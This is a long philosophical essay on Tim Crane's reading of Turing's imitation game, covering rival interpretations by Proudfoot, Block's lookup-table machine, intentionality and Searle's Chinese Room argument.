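# Tim Crane on the Turing Test and Whether Conversation Can Show Thought

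## What Turing proposed and how Crane reads him

Tim Crane is a British philosopher who works mainly on the philosophy of mind. He is Professor of Philosophy and a Pro-Rector at Central European University, and previously held the Knightbridge chair of philosophy at Cambridge. He has written most about thought and computation in *The Mechanical Mind*, an introductory book published in 1995, with a second edition in 2003 and a third in 2016. Crane lists its seventh chapter as "Can a computer think?", and for the third edition he added a chapter on how far thought depends on the thinker's body and surroundings. His other books include *Elements of Mind* (2001) and *The Objects of Thought* (2013). All these books rest on the view that the essential feature of minds is intentionality, their capacity to be about things.

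The question in that chapter title goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer before anyone had built one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game he called the imitation game. People now call it the Turing test when they use it to decide whether a machine thinks.

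### The game and the forecast

Turing's first version of the game has three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's cut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that truthful answers would probably serve her best, though insisting that she is the woman does no good, since the man can type the same thing. The answers are typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter line, so that the players' voices don't reveal which is which.

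Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often in this game as in the game with a man and a woman, so the first game sets the standard for the second. Jack Copeland, who edited the paper for *The Essential Turing* (2004), stresses this against commentators who treat the man-woman game as a distraction. He also doubts some readers' view that the machine has to pass for a woman, because later in the paper Turing gives the part of B to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing described the machine as pretending to be a man.

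Typing also separates a person's physical capacities from the intellectual ones, so that no machine loses because it lacks a face or skin. The questioner may otherwise raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, claiming never to have been able to write poetry, and after about thirty seconds gives the sum as 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

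Turing avoided asking directly whether machines can think because an answer would need definitions of "machine" and "think". If the meaning of those words lies in how people commonly use them, an opinion poll ought to settle the question, which he thought absurd. He instead asked a closely related question in clearer words, whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the imitation game. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he did not quite drop it. He conceded that people would disagree about whether the substitution was fair, and he devoted nearly half the paper to nine objections and his replies.

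Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers could be programmed to play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. Guessing alone gives a 50 per cent chance of being right, and Turing was predicting a machine that misleads the questioner in at least three games out of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the percentage and the five minutes are part of this prediction rather than a pass mark, and anyone who runs the test can choose other values. Elsewhere Turing guessed that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass an unrestricted version. He also predicted in the 1950 paper that by the end of the century, educated opinion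 would have shifted so far that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### What a pass would mean

If a machine does well in the test, one could hold that it therefore thinks, because thinking consists in behaving in the right way. This is the constitutive claim. The evidential claim is that the machine's behaviour is good evidence of thinking, but might still mislead. Someone who accepts the evidential claim can change their mind after learning how the machine produces its answers, while for someone who accepts the constitutive claim, the machine's method has no bearing on whether it thinks.

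Many readers have taken Turing to make the constitutive claim. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, a survey of the test's first fifty years, credits him with an "elegant operational definition of thinking", meaning one that defines thinking by a procedure for detecting it. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges reads him the same way. The philosopher Ned Block takes the test to express a conception of intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, traces these readings to 1952, when Wolfe Mays, a colleague at Manchester, described Turing's criterion as behaviourist.

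The philosopher James Moor is the best-known of those who read the test as a source of evidence. He holds that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good inductive grounds for attributing thought to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours a more graded version, in which each success should raise one's confidence somewhat, and many long games against skilled questioners should raise it far more than one short game against a novice. A run of bad results could lower it again.

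Turing's text is fairly strong evidence that he was not defining thinking. He himself raised the worry that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would think but fail the test. So, Copeland argues, doing well in the game cannot be what "thinking" means, and Turing claimed only to offer a "criterion". In the 1952 discussion, Turing refused to define thinking, and added that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head.

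These points do not fully refute the constitutive claim. One could say that conversing in the right way is one form of thinking among several, so that whatever converses in that way thereby thinks, while other things may think differently. That claim would not be a definition, and it is compatible with the passage about very different machines. Copeland's position is more modest. He takes Turing to be committed to the principle that whatever plays the game satisfactorily thinks, but only as a truth about the actual world, not about every imaginable world.

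### Crane's reading

In *Against Intelligence*, a pair of lectures for Lisbon on 28 and 29 April, Crane (2026) says that Turing tells us almost nothing about intelligence. He observes that the word "intelligence" occurs only twice in Turing's paper, and "intelligent" only once. The same count appears in PhilEvents' notice of *Against Intelligence* (2026), a lecture he gave under the same title in Melbourne on 29 July.

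The count is right if it includes the title. In the body of Turing's paper, "intelligence" occurs once, in the last section, where he compares training a machine with evolution and remarks that a human experimenter, by using intelligence, should be able to speed the process up. "Intelligent" occurs in the same section, where he writes that intelligent behaviour presumably consists in a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, one that does not end in randomness or pointless loops. This is one sentence in a 28-page paper, and he builds very little on it. "Think" and "thinking", by contrast, appear in the opening question, in the name he gives his criterion and in much of his argument with his critics.

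In the abstract for the University of Lisbon's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026* (2026), Crane concludes that Turing was really interested in whether computers can think, and how we could tell. This reading fits Crane's own view that "intelligence" is a word for grading performances and does not name a capacity. One can accept his account of Turing without accepting that view.

Crane's reading fits the 1950 paper well, with one awkwardness. Turing called the question whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, which is odd if it was the question he really cared about. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, a commentary on the paper, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Harnad, Turing starts with an equivocation and goes on to consider whether machines can do what thinkers like us can do, which is observable, whereas thinking is an internal state. Crane's phrase "how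 we could tell" is compatible with some of this. If conversation is how we tell whether something thinks, a question about performance can reasonably stand in for one about thought, and Turing could have dismissed the original wording while still caring about its subject.

The phrase also suggests that Turing, as Crane reads him, makes the evidential claim, because a way of telling is a way of finding out about something else. This inference rests on three or four words, and Crane does not discuss the choice in the abstract.

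### Proudfoot's rival reading

A word count of one paper is limited evidence. Turing called his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory "Intelligent Machinery", and he reused the phrase in the title of a 1951 talk. The report's last section is headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and Proudfoot bases a different account of Turing's aim on it in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

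Turing writes in that section that the extent to which we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has discovered its rules, does not. Turing then describes an experiment in which A and C are rather poor chess players and B operates a "paper machine", carrying out a chess program by hand with pencil and paper. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing adds that he had tried something like this. Proudfoot thinks this was the first imitation game, and that the remarks about an emotional concept explain why Turing proposed it. The 1950 game extends the contest from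 chess to conversation.

Proudfoot argues that an emotional concept is, in current philosophical terms, a response-dependent one. The stock example is colour. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal viewers in normal conditions. On her reconstruction, Turing's criterion is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average questioner in an imitation game with no restriction on topic. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that are logically possible but that nobody could build. The condition is only sufficient, so a thinking machine might still fail the test. The criterion fits neither the constitutive nor the evidential claim. The questioner's response is part of what makes the machine a thinker, so the machine's behaviour alone is not enough, and the response is not evidence of some further fact inside the machine.

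Proudfoot also draws on *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January of that year. Turing said there that the questioner has to be taken in by the machine's pretence. He agreed with the mathematician Max Newman that the judge may not go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. He also said that once one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. Proudfoot concludes that for Turing no inner state or process constitutes thinking. She also argues that hiding the contestants, demanding deception and scoring the questioner's mistakes would be a strangely roundabout way to measure a machine's behaviour, but makes sense if the point is the questioner's response.

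The argument is weakest where it moves from what we regard as intelligent to what is intelligent. The 1948 sentences are about what we regard as intelligent. Peter Millican reads them as a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that if the questioner in the imitation game imagines intelligence in the machine, that is exactly what counts in the machine's favour. This is a good point about the game, but the donkey-work remark is open to the same doubt, because Turing may have been describing a habit of mind that he thought mistaken. The ban on going behind the scenes could also be just a rule about which evidence the judge sees, like the rule about typing.

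Proudfoot and Crane can agree that Turing was not looking for a special faculty called intelligence, but they disagree about thinking. Proudfoot finds no sign that Turing distinguished testing for intelligence from testing for thinking, so she applies what he wrote about intelligence in 1948 to thinking as well. Crane's reading depends on keeping the two separate. Turing's change of wording in 1950 gives Crane some support, but it is weak evidence that Turing had changed the subject, because the 1950 paper reuses the earlier paper's experiment and list of objections. The history therefore seems to favour Proudfoot on this point.

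Turing's own comparison of the game to an oral examination favours Crane's phrase "how we could tell". If Proudfoot is right, the questioner's verdict helps to make it true that the computer thinks, so there is less to find out than Crane's phrase implies. But Turing says that the game, with the other contestant left out, is like an oral examination, which examiners use to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A candidate who has learnt it parrot fashion and fools the examiners still does not understand it. Proudfoot could answer that her criterion calls for an average questioner and a free choice of topics, unlike an examination where a single examiner may be tired and has to follow a syllabus. Those conditions would make mistaken verdicts rarer, but her reading requires that such verdicts be impossible.

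## Does behaving like a thinker show that something thinks?

Crane's general view of the mind is that thoughts are inner states that cause what people say and do. A cause is not the same thing as its effects, so his view implies that understanding is more than giving the right answers. An oral examiner can therefore be mistaken in passing a candidate who has learnt the subject by rote.

### Thoughts as causes

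Crane calls his position the mechanical view of the mind. In *The mechanical world picture*, which opens the third edition of *The Mechanical Mind*, he describes the mind as a causal mechanism, a natural part of natural organisms that works in a systematic and regular way. By "mechanical" he means only that the mind belongs to a world of causes that follow natural laws, not that it works like clockwork. So the view does not by itself imply that a computer could think. Crane connects the question of whether a computer could think with the puzzle of intentionality, which is how a state of any mechanism could be about something, as the belief that Nixon visited China is about Nixon and China.

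The causal part of the view starts from how people understand each other. *Mind-Body Problem*, a reader's notes on Crane, gives the example of a man who glances outside and then fetches an umbrella from a closet on his way out. Most of us would say that he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, but he might act the same way if he were returning the umbrella to a friend. We prefer the first explanation because we assume that he sees roughly what we would see, dislikes getting soaked as most people do, and avoids needless trouble. On the causal view, the thought we attribute to him causes his behaviour, and without it he would have left the umbrella where it was.

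Crane describes the same route in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, and calls it a fairly standard way of motivating the picture. He finds it "overwhelmingly plausible" that the mind is a causal mechanism that affects behaviour. He regards the rest of the mechanical view, including the idea that thinking is computation, as detail.

Behaviourists disagree, because they hold that behaviour is all there is to having a mind. An obvious objection is that people have many thoughts they never act on. As Block explains in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, behaviourists therefore appeal to dispositions, meaning what someone would do in various circumstances. But they have to describe the circumstances and the behaviour without using mental words, and Block thinks people underestimate how hard this is. Even "throwing" is partly a mental description, because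 the same motions might be a dance to shake off ants. Similarly, a man who expects rain will take his umbrella only if he wants to stay dry, so one can't say what the belief disposes him to do without mentioning a desire.

### Thinkers that would fail

Passing the Turing test is not necessary for thought. Infants and dogs can't hold a typed conversation, but when a dog runs to the door as its owner picks up the lead, we're inclined to give the same kind of explanation as we do for the man with the umbrella. Descartes would have rejected that explanation because, as Crane recounts, he thought he could explain all animal behavior mechanically, and so took animals to be machines without any mentality. Crane can't reject it for that reason, since he thinks the human mind is a mechanism too.

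Turing allowed that a thinking machine could fail the test, so none of this counts against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the test adds the example of a machine with moral objections to lying. If asked whether it was a machine, it would say yes and fail immediately. How much a failure shows therefore depends on what is taking the test. A dog would fail whether or not it had thoughts, so its failure is no evidence either way. We learn a little more when a machine fails despite being designed for conversation and willing to pretend to be human.

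### Could something pass without thinking?

The causal picture also gives an argument that passing is not sufficient. Crane supplies the first premise, and the other steps apply it to Turing's game:

1. Thoughts are inner states that cause behaviour.
2. Something other than thoughts could cause the same conversational behaviour.
3. A behavioural criterion cannot distinguish the two cases, because it takes account only of the behaviour.
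4. So passing the Turing test does not guarantee thought, though it may still be evidence of it.

The argument depends on its second premise, which doesn't follow from the first. Even if thought is distinct from conversation, open conversation might be so demanding that only thought could produce it. The argument needs an example of something that converses without thinking, and Block offers two.

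The modest one is a real program, a variant of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and turning the user's sentences around. In 1991 the Boston Computer Museum held a restricted Turing test, and five of the ten judges took the program for a person. The rules forbade tricky questions. Block, one of the referees, admits that the referees didn't enforce this, but most of the judges knew too little about computers to think of such questions anyway.

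Choosing judges who are good at thinking about thinking does not fix the definition, because a definition of thinking that mentions good thinkers is no longer behaviourist, and even the best thinkers make mistakes. According to Block, the most one can claim is that if our best thinkers judge that something thinks, it is rational for us to believe it, which is the evidential claim rather than the constitutive one.

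Block's other example would fool any judge. He described a version of it in 1978 and analysed it at length in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and other philosophers call it "Blockhead". Suppose the test lasts an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and nobody types infinitely fast, so the judge could type only finitely many things. Programmers list every possible opening remark and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, and they continue until the hour is used up, producing an enormous tree of conversations.

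To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imagine what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bubbles. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types gibberish, she might say that her nephew warned her about weird messages. During the test, the machine only finds the place in the tree that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. It does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a jukebox.

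Block allows that a machine could process information differently from a human brain and still be intelligent, but he says that this one is not. The causal picture helps explain why. Crane cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's observation that anyone who believes that Anthony loves Cleopatra must also be able to entertain the thought that Cleopatra loves Anthony. A person uses the same grasp of Anthony, Cleopatra and love in both thoughts. In Block's machine, the replies about the two cases are separate entries, and a programmer could change one without affecting the other. The machine contains nothing that functions as a belief about Anthony by influencing whatever it says about him.

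### McDermott's defence of the table

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) says that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, but he does not. He thinks people look at the simple program that searches the table and find it stupid, when they should consider the table as a whole.

McDermott points out that the table could be generated from a program instead of from replies made up by programmers. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, or at least everything about it except conscious experience. An automatic procedure could turn that program into a table, much as a programmer might speed up a calculation by replacing it with a list of precomputed results. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the model. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the model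 with mental states should also credit the table with them. The table would have the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan, so nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that it is intelligent.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the feeling that a table must be stupid, but it is less convincing against the causal picture. A list of square numbers gives the same answers as a program that multiplies, but looking up a number in the list isn't multiplying. We might credit the original model with the belief that it is raining because one of its states, together with its other states, influences many of its answers. Working out all the answers in advance preserves the answers but may not preserve that state. McDermott could say that each place in the tree is itself a state, and that the judge's remarks move the machine from one to another. But each of those states produces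 a single reply before giving way to the next, whereas a belief influences many. So it seems the table could lack thoughts even if the model had them.

The defence would not restore the constitutive claim, and McDermott says that he isn't trying to shore up the test. He credits the table with intelligence because of its relation to an intelligent program. A second table with exactly the same entries, produced by a fantastic accident, would behave identically but have no such relation. To count the second table as intelligent, McDermott would have to say that matching behaviour is enough, which is the point in dispute.

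### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The table would have to be enormous even for a short conversation. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, or about 10⁴³⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but the table can't omit all of them, because the judge is free to type nonsense and the machine needs a reply to it. If the judge contributes half of the words, the table has to cover 20,000⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10²¹⁵, even with only one stored reply to each. Typing 100 words takes only two or three minutes, whereas Block's test lasts an hour.

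Block accepts that the machine is physically impossible but says this doesn't matter to his argument. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to pass the Turing test", an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and couldn't exist even in a universe with different physical laws. The description of the machine contains no contradiction, so the definition is wrong.

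Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, answer that Blockhead matters only if Turing was defining thought. If his claim was only about the actual world, a machine that can't exist there is no counterexample. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't offering a definition, but says he doesn't see what difference possible worlds make. They do make a difference to someone who wants to use the test. A University of Oxford (2018) lecture on Turing makes the practical point that we value behaviour generated cleverly with limited resources. Since Blockhead could not exist, impressive behaviour in practice has to come from something that works this way.

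A complete lookup table is therefore no threat to the evidential claim, because it is physically impossible. A judge who has had a long and varied conversation can be sure that the other party isn't one. But this does not show that every mechanism small enough to build must be a thinker if it passes. One PC version of ELIZA took only 200 lines of code, though a skilled judge could easily trip up that kind of program. McDermott also reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. That rule would exclude Blockhead, but the test would no longer be purely behavioural, because someone would have to inspect the program.

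The strength of the remaining evidence depends on how often unthinking machines would pass. As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten thinking machines would pass, but only one in ten unthinking machines. A pass would then multiply by nine the odds that a machine thinks. If engineers improved the unthinking machines until nine in ten of them also passed, a pass would no longer change the odds. The judge could not notice this change, because the conversations could be the same as before.

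### The argument from other minds

A defender of Turing can say that all this sets an unfair standard, since behaviour is all we have to go on with other people too. Turing made this reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 refused to accept that a machine had a mind unless it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. As the website Closer To Truth explains, Turing answered that this demand, in its strongest form, means we can know that something thinks only by being it, so nobody could know that other people think. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, starts from the same problem and observes that we all use some form of Turing test on each other.

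This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but Crane does not. He says that we may have no infallible test for consciousness, but we still know what is at issue when a doctor asks whether a patient has lost consciousness. The same seems true of thought. But a defender of Turing needs the stronger claim that a machine's conversation gives us the same grounds for attributing thought as another person's behaviour does.

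One reason to doubt this is that we don't usually know other people only through typed words. The man with the umbrella says nothing, and over the years we see our friends act on what they say. Harnad takes this seriously, and thinks the proper test covers everything a body with a mind can do, including moving about and handling things. How we judge other people supports his more demanding test better than it supports Turing's.

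The causal picture suggests a further reason. When we attribute a thought to someone because of their behaviour, we reason from an effect to its cause, and how good that reasoning is depends on what else we know about the possible causes. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is good evidence of fever if the thermometer has been under a patient's tongue, but not if it has been lying on a radiator. We know a good deal about what could cause other people's speech. Each of us knows from our own case that thoughts lead to speech, and other people have the same kind of body and learnt to talk in much the same way. It would be strange if thoughts produced conversation in one person and something quite different produced it in everyone else. We can reason like this without knowing any neuroscience. We already rely on likeness in the umbrella case, when we assume that the man sees what we see and dislikes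 what we dislike.

Crane describes a dispute over how we interpret other people, but doesn't take a side. Some think that we apply a tacit theory of how minds work, while others think that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place. If the second view is right, likeness may matter even more, because we interpret others by treating them as versions of ourselves and have less reason to trust this method with something that we know works differently.

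A machine in the imitation game lacks this background likeness. We also know that its makers wanted it to pass for a person, so we can explain its human-sounding replies without assuming that it thinks. The same conversation is therefore weaker evidence of thought from the machine than from a person, which weakens the comparison with other people.

Conversation is weaker evidence of thought in a machine, but that isn't evidence that the machine doesn't think. The causal picture doesn't require the inner causes to be made of brain cells, either. If a visitor from another planet conversed sensibly with us, most people would credit it with thoughts, however strange its insides were, probably because nobody designed it to sound human. This suggests that being designed to sound human weakens the case that a machine thinks more than its unfamiliar construction does.

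The rival explanation isn't decisive either, because a designer might find that the only practical way to make a machine converse like a person is to make one that thinks. To find out whether that has happened, one would have to look at how the machine produces its replies, which Turing's rules forbid.

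## Why Crane thinks computation is not enough for understanding

A digital computer produces its replies by computation, which is the processing of symbols by rules that depend on the symbols' form and not on their meaning. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, Crane concludes that we have no good reason to believe that something could think just by being a computer. This is a weaker claim than saying that no computer could think. It rests on his view that thoughts are about things, and that computation doesn't explain how thoughts come to be about things.

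### Being about something

Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, treats intentionality as having two main elements. The first is that intentional states are about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. This looks like a relation between a thinker and a thing, but it is odd because ordinary relations need both parties to exist. Nobody can kick a ball that isn't there, yet people can think about Harry Potter, who doesn't exist. The second is that intentional states present their objects in one way and not another. Someone can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, although Orwell was Blair.

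In the same paper he defends the philosopher Franz Brentano's 1874 thesis that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. Most philosophers of mind rejected this when Crane was writing, usually because of pains and moods. A pain in the ankle doesn't seem to be about anything, and people can feel anxious without being anxious about anything. The American philosopher John Searle was among those who thought this obvious, and he says in a footnote to *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) that undirected anxiety and depression are not intentional states.

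Crane answers that a pain is a way of being aware of one's body. To concentrate on an ache in my hand, I have to concentrate on my hand, which would be hard to explain if the ache were a purely mental object with no essential connection to the hand. Phantom limb pain fits this account too, because people who have it feel that their body extends further than it does, not that a pain is floating in mid-air.

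Crane says that anxious people who can't name what worries them still experience the world as potentially disturbing to them. If their anxiety were just an inner feeling directed at nothing, the same feeling could have accompanied contentment instead. Contentment might then feel to you as anxiety feels to me, which Crane finds very hard to believe.

*The Mark of the Mental* rejects Brentano's thesis, even in a "watered down" form that it attributes to Crane, which says only that intentionality is necessary for being mental. But the dispute about pains has little bearing on whether machines can think. Both sides agree that beliefs and thoughts are about things, so on either view a machine without intentionality would have no thoughts.

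In 1998 Crane also defended the other half of the thesis, that only minds have intentionality, which matters more here. If it is true, a machine whose states were really about things would have a mind. Crane says that if the mental is itself physical, then some physical things have intentionality, so he isn't claiming that nothing physical could have it.

### Getting things wrong

Smoke means fire, in the sense that fires regularly cause smoke. Some philosophers hope to explain intentionality by building on regularities like this one. Crane says in his encyclopedia entry on intentionality that such theories have had great difficulty with misrepresentation.

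Suppose that my belief that there is a fire is simply a state that fires cause in me, and that the state means whatever regularly causes it. If stage fog in a theatre also regularly causes it, the state means "fire or fog". Then I haven't made a mistake when fog makes me run out of the theatre shouting, but obviously I have. We could say that the state is supposed to respond only to fires, but then we need to explain "supposed to" without assuming that the state already represents fire.

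Crane concluded in 2003 that the attempts he had examined to explain representation in non-mental terms had fundamental problems. He suggested that the theory of mind may have to treat representation as a basic concept, without analysing it further. Correctness and incorrectness would then be basic too, because representing the world as being a certain way means being right or wrong about it.

The suggestion is rightly tentative. The failure of several theories is some evidence that no theory of that kind will work, but someone may find a better one. Crane's doubt about computers depends only on the claim that computation doesn't explain representation, not on the stronger claim that nothing can ever explain it.

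### Two questions about computers

Whether a computer could think and whether the human mind is a computer are separate questions, though they're easy to confuse. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Our minds might work by computation but also need something else that ordinary computers lack, or a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours.

Crane distinguishes between computing a function and merely being describable by one, which helps with the question about human minds. A function pairs each input with an output, as addition pairs 7 and 5 with 12. According to *General Computability*, a reader's notes on *The Mechanical Mind*, a system computes a function only if it uses representations of the input and the output.

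A pocket calculator computes functions such as addition. Its keys and display show numerals, which stand for numbers, so it gives a wrong answer if it shows 13 when someone adds 7 and 5. A function also describes how the planets move, and an astronomer can use it to compute their positions next year from their positions and velocities now. But the solar system doesn't compute that function, because nothing in it stands for those positions, and no movement of Mars could count as a wrong answer.

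A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and it can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The notes argue that even if a Turing machine could model a person perfectly, this would show that a function describes the person, as one describes the planets, but not that the person thinks by computing. To show that the person computes, one would have to find symbols inside the person and processes that operate on them.

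In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) uses the word "computer" more loosely than Crane does. He says that anything we can simulate computationally can count as a computer, so our brains are trivially computers. Crane's distinction avoids this result, so whether the mind is a computer becomes a substantive question.

Crane takes seriously the hypothesis that thinking is computation in an inner language, often called Mentalese. But he says the hypothesis takes representation for granted. It might explain how a thought about rain leads to a thought about umbrellas, but not what makes the first thought a thought about rain.

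This also suggests why being a computer isn't enough for thinking. If a system computes only when its symbols already represent something, computing can't be what gives them meaning. People give the calculator's numerals meaning by using them to stand for numbers. A defender of thinking machines could reply that a complicated enough system of symbols might acquire meaning without help from its users. Searle meant his best-known argument to rule this out.

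### The Chinese Room

Searle asks us to imagine that he is locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, which are questions, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by shape. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing by hand what a computer does, much as Turing's player B worked through a chess program with pencil and paper.

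In Searle's 1980 version, some of the questions are about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The question is whether he ate it. Programs like those of Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer such questions, and Searle was arguing against the claim that they literally understood the stories. In the room, Searle would give the right answer without knowing that the story was about a hamburger.

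The 1990 version sets out the argument in steps. Its first premise, which Crane does not dispute, is that programs are formal, which means that they specify what to do with symbols without mentioning what the symbols mean. The same string of symbols could record a chess game or a week's rainfall, and the program would run in the same way.

Searle adds that minds have contents, so when he thinks about an election, his words are about the election. Crane also accepts that thought has this property, called intentionality.

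The controversial premise is that having the symbols and the rules is not enough to have the meanings, or in Searle's terms, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The room is meant to show this, because the man has all the syntax and still doesn't understand a word. If all three premises are true, running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind. Searle stresses that this shows only that computers would not think just because they ran the right program, not that they cannot think.

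According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the baskets, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point at issue.

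The second half of this answer seems right, but the first half is weaker than it looks. A man's failure to understand something doesn't show that nothing going on inside him understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a related case by David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, and they might find it incredible that together they produce someone who does, but they would be wrong. So what the man in the room notices may not be a good guide to what the system understands.

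Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads us in another way. Edmonds (2024) explains in *Thought experiment 1* that the story suggests a man flicking quickly through a manual, whereas imitating human language would take billions of lines of code.

Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too weak and oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Crane mentioned this example in 2003 when explaining how a physicalist might argue that imagination can mislead us.

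These replies show that we can't settle whether the system understands Chinese by imagining ourselves in the room, but I don't think they show that it does. They do less to weaken Crane's point about representation, because that point doesn't depend on what the man would notice. Crane argues that symbols and rules don't explain meaning, wherever in the system we look for it.

### Adding legs and ears

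Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing, but propose connecting it to the world. They would put the computer in a robot, attach television cameras, and let its output move the robot's arms and legs. The symbol for "hamburger" might then be connected to hamburgers and not just to other symbols.

Searle rejected the robot reply. He imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, though he doesn't know this. The symbols would still be meaningless squiggles to him. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main claim, because they hold that understanding requires causal connections to the world as well as a program.

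Crane seems happy to concede that computation alone is not enough for understanding, a view Edmonds reports in the *New Statesman* of July 2024. But Crane adds that if we give the Chinese Room legs, a nose, hands and ears, "it starts to seem less obvious that this system can't 'understand'".

This remark is cautious, since Crane doesn't say that the robot would understand or how much a nose would help. But it separates him from Searle, who thinks that the robot's program and equipment still wouldn't give it understanding. Nenu's outline in the interview *Tim Crane on Minds, Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* likewise lists "Can a computer think?" and "Can a robot think?" as separate questions.

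Crane and Searle also differ about what a machine would need. Searle argues that brains cause minds, so anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He doesn't insist on brain cells, and he leaves open whether we could build such a thing from other materials. But he looks to the brain's activity for what computation lacks, whereas Crane's remark points to the body and its interactions with the world.

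Searle's man inside the robot is not a decisive objection to Crane. The man doesn't know that the symbols come from a camera, but the robot reply was about the whole robot, so the doubts about memorising the rule book apply here too. But causal connections alone don't guarantee meaning. A thermostat is causally connected to the temperature of a room, and few of us think it has beliefs about the temperature.

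### Reckoning and judgment

Crane's *Computers don't give a damn* (2020) reviewed Brian Cantwell Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. He describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and includes the work of machine-learning systems in it. Melanie Mitchell reports in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that judgment, for Smith, is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment. He expected AI to change the world as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but denied that deep learning, or any proposal yet made for its successor, would lead to genuine intelligence.

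Crane begins his review, in the extract on RealClearBooks, by conceding a good deal to defenders of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Crane says Simon was wrong, but perhaps only about the timing. In the same year Hubert Dreyfus said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. That soon became false, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Crane admits that many of the philosophical arguments against AI from that period "fell flat on their face".

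Crane clearly shares Smith's view that reckoning isn't enough. In 2003, long before Smith's book, he wrote that "reasoning is not just reckoning". The review's subtitle also fits Smith's view, though it describes genuine thinking machines as improbable rather than impossible.

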